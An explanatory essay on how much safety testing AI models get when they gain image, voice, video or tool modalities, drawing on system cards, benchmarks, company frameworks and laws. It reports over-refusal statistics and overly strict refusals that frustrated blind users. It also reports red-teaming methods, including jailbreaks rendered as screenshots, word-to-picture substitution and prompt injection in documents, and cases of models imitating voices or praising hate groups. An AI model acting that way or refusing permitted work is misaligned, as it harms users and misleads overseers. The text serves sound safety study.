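# How much safety testing should an AI model get when it gains images, voice, video or tools?

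## What counts as a new modality, and what does testing one involve?

A modality is a form in which an AI model takes in or gives out information: text, images, audio, video or tool actions. ChatGPT handled only text when OpenAI released it in 2022. OpenAI has since added other modalities and published system cards, which are documents in which a developer reports how it tested a model or product and what it found. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers image input, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers live spoken conversation, the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers images that the chat model itself generates, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a system that operates a web browser and a command line for its user.

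Each time, the developer already had test results for the older model. Only some of those results still held after the addition, and finding out which ones takes time and money.

### Inputs, outputs and tool actions

A new input gives users another way to make a request. The harm from complying may be the same as before, so testers mainly need to check whether the refusals and filters that worked on typed requests still work. A new output can cause harm that text cannot. For example, a spoken reply can imitate a real person, and OpenAI saw rare cases during testing in which GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.

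Tool output acts on software, for example through a click, a command or a call to another program. It can do harm directly, such as by making a bank transfer, while a harmful sentence does nothing until somebody acts on it. Models that use tools also read a lot of material written by strangers. This exposes them to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make the model act against its user.

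Real products combine modalities. GPT-4o, for example, accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, so the number of forms to test grows much faster than the number of modalities. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, including speech over background noise combined with a generated video, for a total of 23,328 tests.

### One request in five forms

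Suppose a fraudster wants a fake invoice that will persuade a company's accounts department to pay the wrong bank account.

If the fraudster types the request, testing is fairly simple. The tester sends the words, reads the reply and judges whether the model helped. Filters can scan both the request and the reply as text.

If the fraudster speaks the request, the model receives an accent, a tone of voice and background noise along with the same words. OpenAI tested GPT-4o by converting existing text prompts to speech with a synthesiser and, in most cases, grading only the text of the reply. It acknowledged that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use, and reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. To test for real calls, testers therefore have to vary the sound as well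 as the words, and talk over the model while it answers.

The fraudster might instead upload a screenshot of the request and ask the model to follow it. A filter that scans only typed text would miss the request. To test GPT-4V, OpenAI converted known jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) into screenshots. It also replaced words with pictures, such as a photograph of a knife for "kill". As a defence, OpenAI extracted text from uploaded images and ran a moderation check on it.

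Screenshots also set a trap for the tester. A model that cannot read the picture cannot comply with it, and so looks safe. Pan and colleagues get round this by asking the model to describe what it perceives, and then counting only the requests it understood:

conditional attack success rate = harmful replies to understood requests ÷ all understood requests

Suppose a model understands 400 of 1,000 screenshots, responds harmfully to 100 of those, and gives no harmful response to the other 900. Its raw failure rate is 10%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the screenshots it understands, is 25%. If the next version reads images better and is otherwise unchanged, the raw rate will rise towards 25%, even though the model is no more likely to help a fraudster when it understands the screenshot.

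In the fourth form, the fraudster asks for the invoice as an image. A text filter can't check the image, so the grader has to look at it and decide whether the letterhead and account details would fool anyone. Sometimes only a specialist can judge. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a bioweapons expert checking whether infographics drawn by the model were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances.

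Finally, the fraudster can hand the whole job to an agent, which finds the accounts clerk's address, makes the invoice and emails it. To test this safely, testers must build an imitation mailbox and website, then judge a chain of steps, most of which look innocent on their own. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and measured how often it did so. That check protects an honest user from the model's mistakes but doesn't stop a user who is committing the fraud.

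The user may also be the victim if the fraudster plants the instruction in a document the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% on attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% on attacks hidden in outside content. The two tests used different attacks, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but a developer that tested only the chat would have missed the higher one.

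### The stages of a launch test

Developers need to explore what a model does with a new modality before anyone can write tests for it. This exploration often begins inside the company. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend using internal teams at this stage because their first observations can guide the outside testers who follow. For GPT-4o, ten outside testers began in March 2024 with an unfinished model that handled only speech and text. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings about an unfinished model can become obsolete once the developer improves it or adds safeguards.

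Next comes red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully. Planners first decide which risks concern them, or as Ahmad and colleagues put it, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" They then choose testers with suitable backgrounds, decide which version of the model the testers may use, and write instructions for recording findings. In the later phases of red teaming GPT-4o, OpenAI used 30 testers, then 65, then 65 again. Over these phases it added images, longer conversations and finally video, and it had the last group use the ordinary iPhone app instead of an internal tool.

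Red teaming doesn't involve a standard amount of work. Its methods and goals vary across industry, academia and government, so two cards can both report red teaming and describe very different efforts.

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers turn what they find into automated evaluations. After human testers had finished attacking OpenAI's 2025 image generator, the company converted thousands of their conversations into a test that it could rerun whenever the system changed. It also used its content policies to generate thousands of synthetic conversations, which covered parts of those policies more thoroughly than the human testers had. A fixed set like this is good for catching old failures that return, but much less useful for finding a kind of failure that neither the testers nor the policy writers had thought of.

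Another model then usually grades the replies by comparing each one with the company's policy. Because a single judgement can be wrong, developers often ask for several. OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements for ChatGPT Images 2.0. Pan and colleagues had five different models vote and sent three-to-two splits to human reviewers. More judgements do not correct an error that every judge shares, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that automated labels may be wrong.

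Once it has the grades, the developer can set its filters. A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Making a filter stricter generally raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI tuned one filter to label doubtful photographs as showing a child, because its image generator was not supposed to edit realistic pictures of children. The filter reached a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80, so it missed about 3 in 100 pictures of children, and about 1 in 5 of the pictures it labelled "child" did not show one.

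The last stage is staged release, which means opening a product to few users or with features switched off, and widening access later. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, began trying GPT-4V in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, and had 16,000 by September. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory disabled and tight limits on what its command line could fetch from the internet. A staged release is both a safeguard and further testing, since early users run into problems the red team didn't test for.

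### The safety stack and its two scores

A safety stack is the set of layers that can stop a harmful result: the model's own refusals, checks on inputs and checks on outputs. In the 2025 image generator, the chat model could refuse to generate an image. If it went ahead, a filter checked the prompt, and another layer checked the finished image before the user saw it.

A test can measure one layer or the whole stack, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing which. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a newer voice model, red teamers worked with every system-level safeguard turned off. The main test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 measured the whole stack. Low failure rates in the GPT-Live exercise would be evidence about the model's training, but low rates in the Images test could come from a good filter even if the model itself often produced unsafe output.

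OpenAI reported two scores for its 2025 image generator. The not_unsafe score measures how often the system avoids producing output that breaks the rules. The not_overrefuse score measures how often it avoids over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that the rules allow. Neither score is useful alone, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect not_unsafe score and a system with no safeguards gets a perfect not_overrefuse score.

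In OpenAI's tests on prompts from human red teamers, adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters reduced harmful outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

The trade-off looks poor on these prompts, but red teamers write unusually awkward ones. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1% with or without the extra layer. The layer also barely reduced harm on those prompts, raising not_unsafe from 0.929 to 0.932. How much a safeguard reduces harm, and how many wrongful refusals it causes, therefore depend heavily on which prompts the tester chose.

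One way to make the two scores comparable is to write the prompts in pairs. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, matches each harmful request with a harmless rewrite that keeps the same people, objects and setting. In the invoice example, the harmless version might ask for an invoice from the user's own business. A system that blocks both requests is reacting to the invoice rather than to the fraud.

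Not every card reports both a safety score and an over-refusal score. OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra model as better than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. But its cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 give figures for harmful pictures and no over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work those systems block.

### What a testing budget consists of

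Ahmad and colleagues say external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, but they give no figures, and system cards seldom include any. VentureBeat reported that 16 security researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent. If that means 40 hours each, the testing took 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one specialist.

Elsewhere the reader has to infer effort from counts of people, prompts and rounds. These are the main things a developer spends, with a published figure for each:

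| Part of the budget | Published example |
|---|---|
| Expert hours | 16 researchers, 40 hours, ChatGPT agent (VentureBeat) |
| Number of testers | More than 100 outside red teamers, GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Prompts | 3,112 adversarial prompts, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) |
| Model runs | 6,944 images from those prompts in "thinking" mode (OpenAI) |
| Graders | Consensus of ten automated judgements (OpenAI) |
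| Calendar days | Early March to late June 2024, GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Outside access | Two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o after its text version was public (OpenAI) |

These counts are easy to misread. The tester counts for GPT-4o's four phases add up to 170, but OpenAI put the total only at "more than 100" people, so some testers probably took part in more than one phase. The counts also don't show how long each person spent testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by number of testers, duration and expertise, and a reader needs all three to compare two launches.

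Automated testing has its own costs, which multiply with the number of prompts, runs per prompt and judgements per image. If the grader made ten judgements of every image from the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI paid for nearly 70,000 judgements. OpenAI had rerun the prompts because the first pass produced too few rule-breaking images to measure the filters' recall properly. More runs are needed to measure the filters when a model produces fewer of these images.

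### Converted tests, native tests and inherited assessments

The easiest way to reduce testing work is to convert existing text tests into the new modality. The standard example is GPT-4o, for which text tests were converted into synthesised speech. Converted tests take little effort to make and let a developer compare text and audio on the same questions, but they reveal little about behaviour that occurs only in the new modality.

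A native test starts from the way people use or abuse the new modality. For GPT-Live, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations, removed personal information, and picked cases that its earlier voice models had handled badly. It found that such recordings often contain longer histories, more ambiguity and more persistent pressure than invented prompts, and cautioned that good results on invented prompts may not carry over to real use. Even this test may be only partly native, because OpenAI describes transcribing the audio before generating the model's response, and it is unclear how much of the original sound reached the model.

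An inherited assessment is a risk judgement carried over from an earlier model or modality without new tests. Developers are most tempted to rely on one in place of dangerous-capability evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, and can require scarce experts. A company's safety framework, its published policy on when it tests for severe risks and how it must respond to the results, can allow inherited assessments. In a footnote to the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI carried over GPT-4's assessment for areas including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change the model's capabilities in those areas.

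The argument was plausible for that model. Red teamers found that GPT-4V was unreliable at recognising drugs from drawings of their chemical structure, and that its instructions for making dangerous compounds contained errors. But the argument depends on the model reading images poorly, so it would need a new justification for any later model that reads them well.

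## When do company policies and laws require new tests?

Developers now have written rules for when they can reuse an old risk assessment, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a safety framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not require new tests just because a model gains a modality. Testing depends mostly on whether the model has become more capable of causing severe harm, which each company largely judges for itself.

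### OpenAI: significant new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold for each. Under section 3.2, the framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on OpenAI's safeguards already deals with the risks.

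OpenAI gives several examples. The most relevant to modalities is a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, which includes "significant new features" only if they make the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

If a model explains virology no better aloud than in writing, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its old report still applies when the model gains live voice, even though that is surely a significant new feature. Image input is a harder case, because a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment may help a novice in ways that a text model can't. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

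Tools are more likely than voice to trigger new tests because they appear in the thresholds. A model can reach the Critical biological threshold by completing the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. The Critical cyber threshold also refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI aims to test models with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A thorough test of the original model may therefore already have covered some of the tools it gains later.

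Even when OpenAI's framework applies, it may require only modest testing. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations, but slower work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, is required only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing.

This version dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing thresholds and rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. By then it had also begun monitoring all use of Astra with tools. That rule depends on a modality, but it requires monitoring rather than new tests.

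### Google DeepMind: modality as a warning sign

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only one of the three whose trigger clause mentions modality. Version 3.1, from April 2026, requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, Google repeats the assessment only if two conditions hold:

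- The model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google screens the model after each round of post-training, the further training that adapts a base model for use. It looks at characteristics such as "provenance, size, modality, and performance on general capability benchmarks". If Google finds a meaningful change, it may run a lighter set of dangerous-capability evaluations to help decide whether the model needs the full assessment. Google therefore considers a new modality, but can still decide that no further tests are necessary.

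The framework's definitions also affect which products get this screening. Google treats two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. So if it used post-training to teach an existing Gemini model to speak, the result would go through the screening. A video generator trained from scratch might not count as a frontier model, because Google reserves that term for general models whose reasoning and agentic abilities are close to or beyond those of its other models. Google may choose to screen other models too, but doesn't commit to it.

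The screening may also miss some changes because it normally follows a training run. If a product team connects an unchanged model to a speech synthesiser or a new tool, no training run triggers the screening. Google tries to reduce this problem by testing models with the kinds of additional software that people are likely to build around them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still applied this version's thresholds in October.

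### Anthropic: regular reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and includes evaluations of their capabilities and behaviour.

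Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that sabotage important work. Neither rule mentions modality.

If Anthropic gave an existing Claude model a new voice mode, the model probably wouldn't count as significantly more capable, so Anthropic could wait until its next Risk Report to cover the change. The wait could last almost seven months, because a report can describe the company's models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after publication. Even then, Anthropic can analyse similar models together and doesn't have to test the voice mode separately.

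Still, a regular report has an advantage over the other two companies' triggers because it can show the combined effect of several small changes that each seemed too minor to test at the time.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also required the company to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in training methods. A developer can add a modality with a much smaller increase.

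### The EU code: tests in the relevant modalities

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 (interface, 2025), and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

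The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closer than any of the company frameworks to a rule about modalities. Under Measure 3.2, signatories must evaluate a model in the modalities relevant to the risk they are assessing. A developer assessing whether a talking model could manipulate voters would struggle to justify testing it only in text. It could more easily argue that text tests are enough when the risk is biological weapons.

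Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined their case for its safety. Measure 7.6 gives access to additional tools as an example of such a change. For their most capable models, signatories must generally update the report at least every six months.

The chapter requires less of a developer when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

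A new model can inherit the earlier model's assessment only if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the developer does not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. A text model with an added voice would probably meet the first condition if the benchmarks were in text. It could still fail the second, for example if a convincing voice made a new kind of manipulation possible. However, the developer makes the initial judgement about whether the second condition is met.

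OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the code, covers four risks. Of these, manipulation seems the one that voice and video are most likely to increase. It is also the one for which OpenAI thinks monitoring after launch may work better than evaluating the model beforehand. The code's requirement to test in the relevant modalities may therefore have little effect on manipulation, where such testing would matter most.

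### California and New York: disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The report has to list the modalities of output the model supports. The public can learn from the list that a model now produces speech or images, but the listing requirement doesn't require the developer to test those abilities. The list covers only outputs, so a developer that adds image input to a text model may have nothing to add to it.

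Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework that includes how they decide when a model is substantially modified. Each developer can therefore decide which changes require a new report, but it must publish its criteria, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

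New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form closely follows the California law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither difference would require a developer to run new tests when it adds a modality.

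The triggers differ as follows:

| Policy or law | Capability or computing power | Changed deployment | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Significant new features, if old reports no longer apply | None |
| Google DeepMind | New capabilities that could undermine the earlier risk judgement | No separate trigger, but modality is part of the capability screening | None |
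| Anthropic | Significantly more capable than models already analysed | None | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| EU code | Material change in capabilities | Additional tools or new uses | Generally every 6 months for the most capable models |
| SB 53 (disclosure only) | Applies above 10²⁶ operations | Substantial modification, as the developer defines it | None for individual models |

### Harms too small to count

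Suppose a model gains live voice, and the invoice fraudster uses it to call the accounts clerk and imitate the clerk's manager. The clerk's company loses $200,000. Would any of these rules have required the developer to test for this kind of fraud?

The fraud would almost certainly not meet either of OpenAI's thresholds for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its document for complying with the new laws sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The fraud would have to work 5,000 times to cost $1 billion, and even then it would probably count as thousands of separate incidents.

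The same is true of many other harms from image, voice and video products. A fake sexual image can do lasting damage to the person it shows, and a user can become emotionally dependent on a companion that talks to them every night. Neither harm comes close to these thresholds. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, but it covers only manipulation that leads to harm on a severe scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through product rules and monitoring.

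Companies deal with most of these harms through product policies. Google's content policies for multimodal output (2026) cover child safety and sexual content, among other subjects. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, brings together its rules against fake accounts and deceptive campaigns, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. Testers can use such policies to decide what to look for. But a ban on sexual images of real people doesn't commit a company to any particular amount of testing before it releases an image generator.

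Other laws address specific harms that AI-generated images, voices and chatbots can cause. The federal Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people against unauthorised imitation of their voices. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take reasonable measures to avoid showing children sexually explicit images. These laws give companies reasons to test, but don't specify which tests a new modality needs before launch.

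The frontier laws may leave this gap because they build on company safety frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The companies had written those frameworks to address catastrophic risks, and the laws kept much of that focus.

### Should companies decide for themselves?

The best argument for leaving this testing to the company is that new modalities need different amounts of it. A button that reads replies aloud in one fixed voice needs far less testing than a system that can imitate anyone's voice. A rule that required the same tests for both would waste time on the button. If the rule also required biology experts to repeat their tests for every voice feature, those experts would have less time for models that had become better at biology. OpenAI also points out that it now releases better models more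 often, so it needs evaluations it can repeat quickly.

Some misuse is also hard to find before launch. Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A tester could have checked whether Claude would write a misleading article, but the networks appeared only once people had access to the product. Anthropic used what it learned to clarify its policy.

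The main objection is that the company deciding whether to test also wants to launch the model. Google's clause depends partly on what Google believes about its own model, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. frontierrisk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

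Companies can also use this discretion to drop a whole category of risk. OpenAI removed persuasion partly on the grounds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond to AI persuasion, but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with it too.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the first misuse does lasting harm. The person in a fake sexual image usually isn't the user who made it, and may learn about it only after it has spread. A company can test before launch whether its image generator will undress a real person in a photograph, using photographs of people who have agreed to take part.

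There is therefore a fairly strong case for letting companies choose which tests to run, but a much weaker one for letting them keep the decision private. OpenAI's short footnote about GPT-4V told readers that the company had reused an earlier assessment and why. None of the three frameworks requires a company to disclose even that much when it decides that a new voice or image feature needs no further tests for impersonation or sexual images.

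## How have image and voice conversations been tested?

OpenAI relied heavily on converted tests for GPT-4V in 2023 and for GPT-4o's voice in 2024. It wrote new voice tests for GPT-Live, which it launched in July 2026. It also ran them on the older voice mode, so the results give some idea of what the converted tests had missed.

### GPT-4V: text tests turned into pictures

When OpenAI prepared GPT-4V for release, it already had tests of how GPT-4 responded to harmful typed requests. It needed to know whether GPT-4V would comply with the same requests if a user put them in a picture.

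In the simplest test, OpenAI turned text prompts that the model should refuse into screenshots. GPT-4V and a separate refusal system together refused all of them. OpenAI counted only refusals as passes, so a model that misread a screenshot and gave a harmless reply about something else would have failed.

Replacing words with images took more work. To make training examples, OpenAI had GPT-4 choose the two most harmful short phrases in each text prompt and then replaced each phrase with an image from the web. Human reviewers threw out poor examples. OpenAI built tests similarly, with up to two images per prompt.

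After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. If the test prompts resembled the training examples, part of this high score reflects practice at one kind of picture puzzle. Real users would be more likely to combine an ordinary photograph with an ordinary question, such as a picture of a neighbour's door lock and "How does this open?", than to write such a puzzle. OpenAI recognised that harmless words and a harmless picture can be harmful together. In its tests, GPT-4V refused typed requests as reliably as the text model did, so the company could concentrate on new problems like this one.

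### New risks in photographs

Some of the new risks had no text tests to convert. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a stranger and ask who the person is, what they are like or where they were standing.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in photographs. It used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and photographs of its own employees to represent private individuals. After OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests, the model refused more than 98% of them, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero.

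OpenAI also tested for unfounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the picture can't support. One test question asked which of the people in an image was more dangerous. Early versions of the model often answered such questions with stereotypes. When testers asked one version to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about her weight. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse all such questions, and the finished model refused every one in the company's test. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped to relax it later for low-risk questions.

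OpenAI used public sets of photographs to test whether the model could tell where a picture was taken, and found that it could usually identify the city at best. OpenAI judged that this made it harder to find someone with the model alone, and its list of refusals for pictures of people doesn't include questions about location. It would need to reconsider whether to allow those questions if a later model could recognise a street.

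Red teamers found problems with GPT-4V that would have been hard to predict from text. The model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when the user named it, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a group or its leaders when the user uploaded a picture. Medically trained testers found that it could confuse left and right on a scan, because a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer. When testers showed it several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. Someone could write a text test for the first problem, but only after thinking to replace the group's name with its emblem.

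### What early users added

More than a thousand developers tried GPT-4V over three months before its release. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August 2023 to see how often people asked about identity, medical problems and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including questions such as "who is this?" Such questions were therefore fairly ordinary, though they might look like attacks in a red-team exercise. OpenAI used the data to revise its tests and safeguards.

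The pilot with Be My Eyes was even more useful because its blind and low-vision testers relied on the model's descriptions. By September 2023 they were asking for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that didn't exist. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the road. Testers noticed that the errors became rarer and less serious during the pilot, so OpenAI could fix some of what they found.

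The testers also wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. They objected to OpenAI's privacy safeguards, which prevented this, and the company began working on a version that would describe faces without naming anyone. An over-refusal test would not have found this problem, because it counts only refusals of requests that the rules allow, and here the rules themselves were too strict for some users.

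Image input has since become a routine part of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers vision in one short section of its general safety tests, whereas GPT-4V had its own system card. This is reasonable for checking that old safeguards still work, but a routine test won't include thousands of blind users trying a new product.

### GPT-4o: text tests read aloud

OpenAI called GPT-4o's spoken conversation Advanced Voice Mode. It needed a way to test safety in speech, and converting its text tests with a synthesiser let it reuse a large existing set. These are the main results that OpenAI reported, where 1 is a perfect score:

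| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe replies | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoided wrongful refusals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI concluded that the model's refusals carried over well from text to speech. The scores support that for these prompts, although 0.93 for speech means 7 unsafe replies in 100, compared with 5 for text. Readers can't tell whether the difference is real without knowing the number of prompts.

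OpenAI's appendix contains a second set of results, from tests it describes in almost the same words as the first. The new model scores 0.99 in text and 1.0 (rounded) in audio. OpenAI doesn't explain why these scores are higher. Audio scores differed by 7 points between the two sets, while text and audio scores differed by only 1 or 2 points within each set. The choice of prompts, model version or grader can evidently matter more than whether the user types or speaks.

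The method had other limits. OpenAI left out or rewrote prompts containing equations or code, which a synthesiser reads badly, though few people would read these aloud to a voice assistant. More seriously, OpenAI usually graded only the words of the reply, so a cruel remark would get the same score in a mocking voice as in a neutral one.

Outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, could test more realistic speech. But in the first of their four phases, each conversation was a single request and reply, and OpenAI describes only the last phase as real-time. So the testers seem to have had relatively little chance to interrupt the finished product as an ordinary caller might.

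OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence about interruptions, noise and echoes, and gave no failure rate for them. It also acknowledged that safeguards for such problems were new or still in development.

### Tests of the voice itself

OpenAI did build some native tests for GPT-4o. The most important checked whether the model imitated the user's voice, which it did in rare cases. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak only in a few preset voices recorded with actors, and added a filter that checks the model's output as it speaks. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the filter ends the conversation.

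OpenAI tested the filter on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on recordings of various people. The filter caught every "meaningful" deviation, a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 1 in 20 of the clips it flagged were flagged wrongly. OpenAI said the filter might be cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary, and that it was working to improve this usability problem. The recall is impressive, but it depends on which deviations OpenAI considered meaningful.

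Another test covered requests to identify a speaker by voice. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse unless the content of the recording gave the answer. If someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model may say that the words are Abraham Lincoln's. After training, it refused 98% of the requests it should refuse, up from 83%. It answered 83% of those it should answer, up from 70%, and wrongly refused the rest.

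OpenAI had more trouble with inferences about the speaker. The model was supposed to refuse questions such as how intelligent a person sounds, and to answer questions about accent cautiously. It did so 60% of the time before the extra training and 84% afterwards. GPT-4V had earlier reached a perfect score on a simpler rule for photographs, which was to refuse such questions.

OpenAI tested accents with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries. It found no difference in how the model applied its safety rules across these voices. But a speech synthesiser generated the test prompts from those samples, so the test did not include the noise of real calls.

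Content can also be more harmful when spoken than when written. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because it can be more evocative than writing, but enforced the restriction with a filter that checks a transcript of the user's request. The filter can catch an explicit request but cannot detect when the user wants a harmless sentence spoken in a sexual tone.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, but its main safety scores for the model include none for emotional reliance. During early testing, the company saw users speak to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." It said this needed further study.

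### GPT-Live: prompts from real conversations

GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, so a user can interrupt it or pause without ending a turn. It can also pass harder questions to a stronger model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article about the launch, explains that the voice model keeps talking while GPT-5.5 works on the answer. Advanced Voice Mode used one model for everything and took turns with the user. GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing, so its testers had fewer forms of input to cover than GPT-4o's testers did.

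OpenAI wrote two new sets of tests. The first used real users' recordings. Higher scores are safer, and "mini" means the smaller version of each model:

| Real users' prompts | Older voice mode | GPT-Live-1 | Older mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
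| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For the second set, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. This let it cover rare situations that might not appear in a sample of real conversations:

| Synthetic prompts | Older voice mode | GPT-Live-1 | Older mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
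|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
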